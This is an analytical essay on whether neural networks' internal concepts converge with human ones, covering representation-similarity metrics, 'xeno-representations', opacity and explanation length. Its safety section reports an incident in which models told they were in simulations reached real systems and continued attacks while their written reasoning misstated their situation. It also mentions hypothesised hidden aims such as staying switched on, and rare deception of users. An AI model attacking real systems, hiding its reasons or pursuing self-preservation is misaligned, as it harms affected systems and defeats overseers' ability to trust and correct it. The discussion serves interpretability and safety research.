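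In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, so a network that learns enough from either should recover the structure behind both. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work well for all the tasks a general-purpose network must do, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

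They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Some networks learn to judge whether two observations tend to occur close together. Under suitable conditions, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

where P(a) is the probability of a in general and P(a | b) is its probability near b. If lightning has a probability of 1% in general and 20% near thunder, the similarity is log 20. Now suppose that each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that different events never produce the same ones. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so a vision network and a language network will learn the same similarities.

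Real images and sentences don't match up so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to show "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture, and that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. The match is closer for colour. The researchers estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from language models trained on text. Both results roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

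Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two claims. Universality of learned concepts is the claim that all neural systems develop the same concepts at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. Universality of learnable concepts is the claim that people can understand a machine's concepts with the right explanation, even if they would never have developed those concepts themselves. Explanatory optimism needs only the second claim. The first would make optimism much easier to defend, since people don't need to have concepts they already hold explained to them, but optimism could be true even if machines and people never developed the same concepts.

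### How much do networks agree?

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues look at which inputs each one treats as similar. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, list the ten others whose activations in a vision model are closest to its own, and do the same for its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

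score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs, k is the length of the lists, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of input i in the two models. Better language models tended to score higher, especially when compared with better vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two lists shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is above chance but modest. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

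Other measures seemed to show convergence too, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that several of them inflate the scores of large models. A wider network represents each input with more numbers. When there are many numbers and few inputs, some measures show similarity even between sets of random data. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities that two models assign to all pairs of inputs. Its spurious score grows roughly in proportion to the network's width divided by the number of inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600 chances of a coincidental match, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

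To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. Let τ be the score that about 95% of the shuffled comparisons fail to exceed. If the highest possible score is 1, a raw score s becomes

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 drops to 0.2, and a raw score of 0.4 drops to zero.

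Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction removed most of the evidence for global convergence. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the score based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were more similar to vision models in which inputs they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with fully matching representations would also have the same neighbourhoods.

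Researchers still disagree about what this result means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. This measure takes the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs in each of two models, then counts the links the networks share. The score also rose with capability, even after calibration. The trend weakened at both scales when the models also had to agree on the lengths of the links or the distances to neighbours. On this account, models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely they are related.

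The level of detail at which models agree may matter more for interpretability. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a crude test, because two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, for instance, a vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The models still agreed on broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On several tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models also didn't continue the earlier trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

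Some of that drop may come from the test itself. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of it to collection size, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when there are more items. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections, so collection size can't explain the whole drop.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which models seem to agree best with vision models.

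### Why agreement between machines is not enough

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show that people can understand their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues treat agreement and human understanding as separate questions, since two networks could converge on a distinction for which humans have no adequate description. Convergence might also begin only at a scale or with a range of data that no human brain can match, in which case machines would share concepts that humans lack. Wentworth's hypothesis avoids this problem only because it separately claims that the shared concepts are human ones.

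Similarity scores are also averages over many inputs, so two networks could represent dogs, cars and colours almost identically and still rely on a few alien concepts in rare but important cases. A low score doesn't show that a network has alien concepts either. A vision model and a language model may score low because images and captions contain different information.

A deeper objection is that similar structure doesn't determine what a network represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy, the difficulty of saying whether an internal state stands for one thing or for "this or that". To use Goodman's example, two networks could group all the emeralds observed so far in the same way, even if one represents them as green and the other as "grue" (green if observed before a certain date, and blue otherwise). *Representation Alignment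 Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet agree on what networks are converging towards.

Evidence about human brains would be more relevant. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the Platonic representation, whatever drives models towards it should also make them more similar to brains. But a match with brain activity wouldn't guarantee that anyone could explain the shared concept, since people's visual systems detected edges long before anyone knew it.

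Koepke and colleagues expect broad agreement between vision and language models partly because both learn from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble humans, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Both points are encouraging for understanding today's language models, which learn largely from what people have written. They apply less to a system like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Huh and colleagues limit their argument for convergence to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that specialised systems may find useful shortcuts that have little to do with reality as a whole.

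### Time, memory and tools

Under strong explanatory optimism, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, people may have "sufficient time", concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools to help them understand a model. These allowances are reasonable, since people understand multiplication even though few can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. But if the allowances are too generous, the principle becomes trivial.

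We can record every calculation that any neural network performs on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Someone with unlimited time could check every line, but would have to start again to find out what the network does with a different input.

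Trusting a machine's answer is different from understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. If an AI assistant says it understands a feature and its predictions about the feature are always right, its user has good reason to believe it but may have learned nothing about the feature.

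It is sometimes hard to judge whether a person understands something. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, with the help of a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy and why checking those cases is sufficient, but many still feel that the proof doesn't explain why the answer is four. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it constantly. If an AI assistant could be part of someone's mind in the same way, a person might count as understanding any model just by owning an assistant that understands it.

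A sensible compromise would let tools store information and calculate but require the person to understand the explanation. Someone who understands a feature should be able to use the explanation to predict how the feature will respond to new inputs and what will happen if researchers change it, and should be able to spot a wrong explanation. A person who looks up details in a notebook can still meet this standard, but someone who asks an assistant for every prediction does not. It also seems reasonable to let several people share the work, since no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but somebody should understand how the parts fit together.

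Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say the explanation should be in a form that people can read, and that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and not at all with the number of inputs. This rules out a list of all the weights or a record of every calculation. The explanation could still be too long for anyone to finish reading, since a length can grow more slowly than the network and still be enormous.

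### What would refute the weak form

A single alien concept would refute the strong form if it was important to the behaviour of a system to which the principle applies. Even many such concepts might not refute the weak form, because researchers would have to show that people can't understand most of the system's important behaviour, even with all the permitted aids.

That requires a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained, the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. They also adopt researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose the measure of precision. An explanation might account for nearly all of a model's choices between broad topics but few of its choices between particular words. Whether the model supports the weak form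 could therefore depend on the measure chosen.

An average can also leave out what people most need to know. Suppose researchers understood 99% of a model's behaviour, and the remaining 1% included the rare occasions when it deceived its users. The weak form would be true of this model by most measures, but would do little to help anyone prevent the deception. Weighting behaviour by how much harm it could do would make the principle more useful for safety and much harder to satisfy.

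Failure to find an explanation can't by itself refute the principle, because a good explanation might exist but be extremely hard to find. A mathematical disproof would be difficult too. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which the axioms can't prove that any particular string of symbols has no shorter description. A proof that one particular large network has no short exact description is therefore unlikely. A disproof would more likely concern a whole class of systems, or rely on known limits of human memory and reasoning.

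Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also accept a sufficiently convincing argument that falls short of proof. A strong empirical case would start with a capable system that does well on new problems and a set of features whose removal destroys most of its performance. Several independent tools would have to find the same features, making an error in the tools an unlikely explanation. People would then have to fail to predict what activates the features or what they do, even with every permitted aid, including long practice on examples. If this kept happening while explanations of other features improved, the weak form would become hard to believe, although its defenders could still say that nobody had found the right explanation yet.

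## The view that some model concepts have no human counterpart

In contrast to explanatory optimism, Pierucci and colleagues conjecture that large language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, after the Greek for "stranger". The weak form of optimism could still be true if a model had a few such representations, but not if they controlled most of what it does.

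### Other ways for AI to be alien

People call AI "alien" for several reasons, many of which have nothing to do with inexpressible concepts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, for instance, describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" because of how it comes about and what it can do. But a chess program can beat every human player even though they all understand the aim it is built to achieve.

Others worry about a model's goals. On the Shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the underlying language model has aims of its own and only plays the part of a helpful assistant. Those aims, such as staying switched on, could be dangerous and still be easy to state.

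An AI system might also produce ideas that people were unlikely to have. Artiles and colleagues describe an "alien space of science" of research directions that make sense but that existing research communities would probably never propose. Kukla would call an idea unabducible for a community if that community could never reach it. But once somebody writes such an idea down, other scientists can understand and test it.

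Pierucci and colleagues' claim is about how a model represents things. It doesn't depend on the model's abilities, goals or originality, so a small, harmless model could contain a xeno-representation even if a superhuman one had none.

### Why a model might have such representations

Pierucci and colleagues write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The xeno-representations are whatever is left:

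X = M ∖ H

This H is narrower than the one in Kim's diagram because it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. The definition does not guarantee that X contains anything.

The flexibility of neural networks is one reason to expect that some model concepts have no human counterpart. Mathematicians have proved that transformers can approximate a very broad class of functions as closely as anyone likes, and these theorems don't require the intermediate steps to make sense to people. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so Pierucci and colleagues expect many of the models' distinctions to be familiar. But training rewards accurate prediction, and a model may form any other distinctions that improve its predictions. This argument shows that xeno-representations are possible, but not that training produces them. The paper's other formal argument, which compares the number of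 possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions, has the same limitation.

Unfamiliarity alone isn't enough. A mermaid is fictional, but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand the combination. Pierucci and colleagues ask instead what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People have no answer, but if a model represents the two as lists of numbers z_A and z_B, it is easy to calculate the points between them:

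z(α) = (1 − α) z_A + α z_B

With α = ½, this gives the midpoint. But any two lists have a midpoint, so this one matters only if the model uses it, for example if moving towards it changes the model's output in a consistent way.

Smell provides a precedent. Neural networks have learned a map of odours from the structure of molecules that places similar smells close together. The map also predicts how the sensory receptors and brains of distantly related animals respond. Researchers could build and use it without having a word for each of its dimensions. But people can smell most of these odours, so they may lack words more than concepts. An electronic nose, which records chemicals through an array of gas sensors, is a closer analogy because its readings correspond to no human sense.

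### Identifying a feature without interpreting it

The search for xeno-representations relies on distinguishing identification from interpretation. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a set of coordinates or a laboratory procedure is enough to pick out a representation for experiments, even if nobody can say what it encodes.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model and call it feature 4071 (the example is adapted from one of the paper's hypotheticals). The feature is strongly active on a deceptive promise in a dialogue, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. It is also active on a description of music that avoids the final chord a listener expects. The researchers can detect the feature in any text by running the model on it and measuring how strongly the feature is active.

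They then change the feature to see what it does. Let Z be its strength and Y an outcome they can measure, such as whether the model revises its plan within the next hundred tokens. The feature affects the outcome if increasing its strength by δ changes the probability of Y:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for an input that produces it. For example, the model might revise its plan in 10% of runs normally, 30% when they strengthen the feature, and 4% when they suppress it. If adding a random direction of the same size leaves the rate near 10%, general disruption is unlikely to explain these changes. To suppress the feature, they need a sensible baseline, such as its usual value on similar texts, because zero doesn't always mean that a feature is absent.

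The researchers have now identified feature 4071 but not interpreted it. They know where it is, which texts activate it and one of its effects, but not what it represents. The label "broken expectations" fits the first examples, but suppose the feature does not activate on jokes or surprise endings, and does activate on some texts that break no expectation anyone can find. Each new label fits the texts seen so far, then fails on the next batch.

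Convincing cases of this kind are hard to invent. The description "a late element that changes the meaning of what came before" seems to cover all the original examples, and the paper acknowledges that people can see partial analogies among them. Eklund's disguise objection applies here too, because describing a xeno-representation well enough for readers to follow may begin to supply the missing concept.

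### What a candidate would have to show

Pierucci and colleagues set three criteria for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing the structure affects the model's computation or behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of what it represents, while the structure itself remains stable.

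The case that a model's concept has no human counterpart is stronger if the structure representing it recurs across different datasets and keeps its shape when researchers alter the inputs in controlled ways. It is also stronger if changing that structure has effects that equally disruptive changes elsewhere don't, if independent methods find related structures, and if people keep relabelling the original structure even though its measured behaviour stays the same.

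A feature can respond very selectively to one kind of input and still have little effect on the output, so researchers have to test its effects separately. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that the most selective features in language models are often not the ones with the largest effects. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend choosing the feature and the outcome on one set of data and testing them on another. Otherwise, researchers who try thousands of feature-outcome pairs will probably find a striking one by chance.

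The paper also proposes describing candidates by their relations to other representations. Researchers might learn that feature 4071 is closer to one known feature than to another, or that some operation reliably combines it with a second feature to produce a third. Pierucci and colleagues consider this a way to understand a representation without translating it. Such knowledge would be useful, but researchers could have it without knowing what the feature means, just as someone can see which words appear near an unfamiliar word in a foreign thesaurus without knowing what that word means.

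### Why known features look so familiar

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, such as sentiment, refusal and the names of cities, which seems odd if models have room for so many strange distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for things they can already name. For example, researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they find persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits, by starting from a written description of a trait. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the search for beliefs and intentions in language models, where researchers typically match internal structures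 to the categories of everyday psychology.

In a review, *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) finds that one method, network dissection, can detect only a fixed set of concepts. It compares the parts of an image that most activate a neuron with the parts that another program has labelled, for instance as an airplane. If the neuron's real concept isn't among the labels, the best match will be wrong. Philosophers call this the "bad lot" problem, because the best explanation in a collection may still be false. Letting people inspect the images helps only partly, because where they see an airplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

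Another method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets users choose the concept. A user might supply pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and the method finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups. Users can test far more concepts this way than with a fixed list, but only ones they can illustrate.

Other methods in the review don't start from labels. Feature visualization, which Olah and colleagues used to study curve detectors, works regardless of what a neuron detects. Completeness-aware concept-based explanation searches for directions that together preserve the information a network needs for its predictions. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels either. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds large catalogues of concepts from a language model using only whether its internal numbers are above or below their average.

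So the search extends beyond concepts that people can already name, but someone still has to recognise what it finds. Räz reports that some visualizations have no discernible meaning, and that the completeness-aware method gives little control over whether its concepts are meaningful. Researchers may therefore discard results that could be xeno-representations. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) requires concepts discovered without labels to match ones that people understand. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), researchers remain reluctant to discover concepts automatically.

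Räz's review therefore supports the claim of a bias, but the bias comes partly from how researchers judge their results, not only from where they look. The review can't show that the methods have missed any xeno-representations, because Räz sets aside content that people can't grasp. For comparison, researchers found high-low frequency detectors by examining neurons rather than by looking for a known concept, and the detectors were still easy to describe.

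### A bias towards simple features

Researchers might miss important features even if they didn't care about naming them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two separate rules, one simple and one complicated. It applied both perfectly to new examples. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple rule accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the complicated one for only about 5%. Principal component analysis, a standard method that needs no labels, finds the directions along which activations vary most. Its leading directions clearly showed the simple rule but barely showed the complicated one.

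This is partly because networks tend to learn simple rules first. When researchers trained a network on the complicated rule first, the difference shrank. A network can also compute a complicated rule in several ways, which spreads the evidence for it over more directions.

Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the strongest signals and overlook others that matter to behaviour. Intervening on features doesn't remove this bias, because researchers usually use the same biased methods to choose which features to change. A strong intervention on one feature may also hide the contribution of another. In the worst case, a network might work like homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, and its activations would reveal almost nothing about what it was doing. But such computation is generally too slow for many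 practical uses, so ordinary networks are unlikely to work this way.

This supports the idea that researchers have seen an unrepresentative sample of features, but it doesn't show that the missing ones can't be put into words. The analysis nearly missed the complicated rule, but the researchers could state it without difficulty because they had written it themselves.

Studies that examine all the neurons in a layer, or a random sample of them, are less vulnerable to a biased search. The recent studies found that most neurons have short descriptions, which is some evidence against a large hidden population of xeno-representations. Features spread over many neurons could still go undetected, and a description that fits the obvious examples may miss part of what a neuron does.

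### Fazi: no common measure

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi had already argued for a much wider gap between human and machine representation. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2021) calls the two incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for comparing them. The term comes from Greek mathematics, and the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to successive scientific theories in 1962.

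Fazi's main example is a network that recognises handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like a vertical oval. The network receives a grid of numbers representing pixel brightness and builds up patterns that, according to Fazi, no human could have abstracted. Fazi also discusses AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no records of human games, so even its training data depended little on human knowledge.

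On this view, two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common. People and machines have none, so a machine's abstractions have no human equivalent. If this is right, explanations designed for human readers may be useful to them without representing what the network does.

This is a far stronger claim than the one Pierucci and colleagues make, since they expect people and language models to share many distinctions. It is also harder to reconcile with the evidence. InceptionV1 also receives pixels and doesn't see curves as a person does, yet Olah and colleagues explained its curve detectors well enough to rebuild them by hand. Shared experience may make communication easier, but it doesn't seem necessary for every shared concept. Fazi could reply that "curve" only approximates what those neurons represent. But the approximation would still be good enough to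 rebuild them, which is more than one would expect if there were no common standard at all.

Fazi's stronger point comes from Kuhn, who distinguished translation from interpretation. Modern chemistry has no word that means "phlogiston", for example, but historians can learn how eighteenth-century chemists used the word. Like the taste of a mango, an incommensurable concept may be untranslatable, but people may still be able to understand it. Fazi mostly says that adequate human representations are missing "at present", but ends by suggesting that there may be nothing to translate because a human representation was never possible.

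### The argument from safety

Safety researchers test models for deception, power-seeking, self-preservation and other behaviours they know how to describe. Pierucci and colleagues agree that these tests are indispensable but point out that the list of behaviours may be incomplete. A model's action might depend on an internal distinction that combines, say, oversight, uncertainty and available tools in a way that fits none of the usual categories. An observer might correctly call the action deceptive and still be wrong about what produced it.

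Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Testers had told Claude models that they were in simulated environments with no internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making the situation clearer didn't reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't present this as a xeno-representation, but it shows that people can misjudge what drives a model's behaviour even when all the relevant concepts are familiar.

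People who hold this view expect the problem to grow when AI systems learn to work together, because training may reward successful coordination whether or not people can follow it. In an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents first learned to communicate in human language and were then rewarded only for succeeding at a task. Their language drifted away from ordinary usage but still helped them do the task. However, a language that people can't read may still express ordinary ideas.

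The practical proposal is to monitor and control such features before anyone can interpret them. If feature 4071 reliably became active shortly before a model attacked a real system, engineers could suppress the feature or use it to trigger an alarm without knowing what it meant. This seems sensible but provides limited protection, because past tests show only what the feature did in them, and without an interpretation it is hard to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

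### What would count as a confirmed case?

Pierucci and colleagues catalogue hypothetical xeno-representations, but they report no experiments and offer no confirmed examples. The catalogue starts with the "echoid", a feature that makes words at distant places in a text more likely to share some detail of spelling. It ends with "xeno folds", structures spread over many parts of a network that no single measurement fully reveals.

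The catalogue shows how loosely the paper uses "adequate". The paper says that people could describe the echoid completely in human terms, which should exclude it under the paper's own definition. It also doesn't specify how accurate a human concept has to be. If "broken expectations" predicted 80% of feature 4071's activity, some researchers would call it an adequate interpretation and others would keep looking.

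The paper also leaves unclear whether people merely lack the concept now or could never have it. It introduces its claim as stronger than any about ideas that people can represent, but then defines xeno-representations by the concepts "available" to people, and expresses hope for their "eventual semantic understanding". If people merely lack the concept now, high-low frequency detectors may have qualified until somebody described them. Xeno-representations would then be fairly easy to find, and people would need only a new concept to understand many of them. If people could never have the concept, xeno-representations would be humanly ineffable, in Kukla's terms, and the proposed experiments couldn't confirm this, just as failure to find an explanation can't refute explanatory optimism.

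Some features that fit their labels badly have turned out to have ordinary explanations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined features extracted by sparse autoencoders from the language model Llama 3.1. An automatic system had labelled one of them "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". When researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff". Another feature, supposedly about wine and coffee, responded to words that followed "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not to "coffee" on its own. The study found no meaningful interpretation for many other features, and it leaves open whether people could understand them.

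Such features may just be faults of the tool. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, notes that an uninterpretable concept can result from a bad model, a bad set of extracted concepts or a bad interpretation. Researchers can't yet tell which of these is the cause, so unstable labels are weak evidence for a xeno-representation.

*Concept frustration* (2026) tests more directly for a missing concept. It looks for contradictions between the way a model organises its inputs and the way a set of human concepts does, which can arise when the set lacks a concept that the model uses. Adding the missing concept changed how the known concepts were arranged and brought the two back into agreement. But researchers could add it only because they could label examples of it. The method can therefore show that a particular list of concepts is incomplete. To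 suggest that a model concept has no human counterpart, researchers would need to find a contradiction that no added concept could resolve.

Repeated failure to interpret neurons can also end suddenly when a network's architecture changes. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 until the architectural improvements that Cammarata describes. The improved network is a different one, so it doesn't show what the original neurons represented. But the original difficulty came from a flawed design, so it wasn't evidence of concepts beyond human reach.

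## How much of a network's internal state can be described?

A feature may resist explanation because people have no concept for what it represents, or because a full description, even in familiar terms, would be too long to use. People who expect to find xeno-representations blame missing concepts, while explanatory optimists can accept a description of any length if it uses familiar concepts and people can summarise the important parts.

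### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that not every property of a network's internal state can be described. A state is a particular set of values for the activations at one point in the network, and a property is any collection of states. For example, "the refusal direction exceeds 0.5" picks out all the states in which it does. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. We could put all possible descriptions in one numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. An idealised network, whose activations can take any value, has infinitely many states, and a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that its properties can't all be matched to entries on such a list. Almost all of them therefore have no description.

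Inventing more languages wouldn't help. If people must be able to define each new language in a finite text, the descriptions in all those languages can still be put on one list. In Kukla's terms, facts about most of these properties would be humanly ineffable.

Real networks store activations with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. Any property can be described by listing its states, but the list may be too long to use. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. A 30-letter alphabet allows only about 10^148 texts of up to 100 characters, so such texts can describe fewer than one property in 10^160. Texts of up to 209 characters would be enough to give each property its own description, but with 100 units, most properties would need a text of more than 10^29 characters.

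The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that the network contains alien concepts, because almost all of these properties are arbitrary. "An even number of units are on" has a short description, but a typical property is a random selection of about half the 1,024 states, which have nothing else in common. Ten light switches, which have no concepts, have exactly as many properties as the ten units, and a human brain has vastly more.

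Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these collections aren't representations and that only experiments can show which ones a trained network uses. A network with a million features would use a tiny share of the available properties, and all of those features could be familiar. Any feature that researchers have located also already has a finite description, made up of the network's weights and a rule such as "feature 4071 is above 0.5". The infinite version of the argument therefore can't explain why such a feature resists interpretation. The finite version does raise the practical question of how long a useful description has to be.

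### Is size the whole problem?

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the behaviour of neural networks is hard to explain because they are so large. Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say, in general, why a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its training data produced its weights.

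Philosophers and computer scientists have blamed five characteristics of neural networks for their opacity. Søgaard tests each one by adding it to a small model that everyone finds easy to follow and checking whether the model becomes opaque. The original models are decision trees, which consist of nested if-then rules, and Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh separate pieces of evidence by probability.

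| Characteristic | Test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A decision tree with millions of nested conditions | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A small Naive Bayes classifier | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A small tree that sorts objects by colour and shape | No | No |
| Internal variables with no assigned meaning | A small tree that uses a compound variable, such as mass | No | No |
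| Learning from small batches of data in a particular order | A network with only two weights | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

Long chains of nonlinear steps are hard to follow mainly because of their length. In one of Søgaard's examples, two simple nonlinear steps in a row return x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that. A person can work this out in a minute, but nobody can keep track of a million nested conditions, even if each one is trivial. Training order is a separate difficulty, because even two weights may have been set by thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded.

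Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque, but acknowledges there is no proof that size is the only source of this opacity. If the hypothesis is right, the obstacle is the amount of detail rather than the kind of concept.

A xeno-representation would be an internal variable with no assigned meaning. Søgaard compares such variables to mass, which is the product of volume and density. People often combine quantities this way, and on Søgaard's account a compound becomes hard to understand only when it combines too many of them. That is probably true of many neurons, but mass is an easy example because people already have the concept. Suppose a tiny decision tree raised an alarm whenever two readings from an electronic nose crossed certain thresholds. Anyone could say why it had raised the alarm, so the tree would be transparent by Søgaard's definition, yet people might have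 no idea what it was detecting. A network's size explains why people can't follow its calculations, but it may not explain why they can't say what a feature represents.

Søgaard also compares networks with people, whose reasoning can be harder to inspect. If all of a doctor's patients with sleep apnoea happened to have bushy eyebrows, the eyebrows might influence the next diagnosis without the doctor knowing it, and nobody could reliably check. With a network, researchers can at least inspect every calculation.

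If a network is too large to describe, researchers can try a smaller model that behaves in nearly the same way. They can often remove 19 out of 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000. Removing more reduces accuracy. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where half a page has to leave out more than a full page does.

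### How short can an accurate explanation be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states this trade-off mathematically. Treat a network as a function f that gives an output for each input, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. Let d(f(x), g(x)) be the distance between the two outputs for input x, and let ε_f(k) be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve:

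ε_f(k) = min over all g with K(g) ≤ k of [ sup over x of d(f(x), g(x)) ]

The theorem is that if k < K(f), then ε_f(k) > 0.

To prove it, suppose that some g with K(g) ≤ k had a worst-case error of zero. Then g would give the same output as f for every input, so they would be the same function, and f would have a program of k bits or fewer. This contradicts k < K(f). The errors can't get arbitrarily close to zero either, because there are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so one of these finitely many explanations has the smallest error.

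Any explanation simpler than the network is therefore wrong about at least one input, but it might be wrong about only one, and that input might never occur. K(f) may also be much smaller than the number of weights suggests, because it is the length of the shortest program that computes f, not the length of the one that training produced. No procedure computes K for every function, so there is no general way to check.

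Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs. Without that restriction, for functions whose outputs change at a limited rate, the complexity needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a table that divides each input into ten steps needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10^20 for twenty. This growth applies to the class of functions as a whole, but some functions in it are simple, such as the average of twenty inputs, which can be described in one line.

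The length of a description also depends on the language. For any two programming languages that can express every program, there is a constant c such that, for every function g,

|K₁(g) − K₂(g)| ≤ c

This holds because a programmer can write one translator and put it in front of every program. If one language has a basic term for some model concept and the other doesn't, the translator includes the definition of that term, so the theory treats the missing concept as a fixed amount of extra length. This doesn't show that a missing concept is only a matter of length for people, because the theory is about machines that can run any program. A person who had the translator might be able to run it without understanding it, like the clerk who works through GPT-2 XL by hand. Results about description length therefore can't settle whether the obstacle is detail or the kind of concept, because they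 assume that every difference between languages is one of length.

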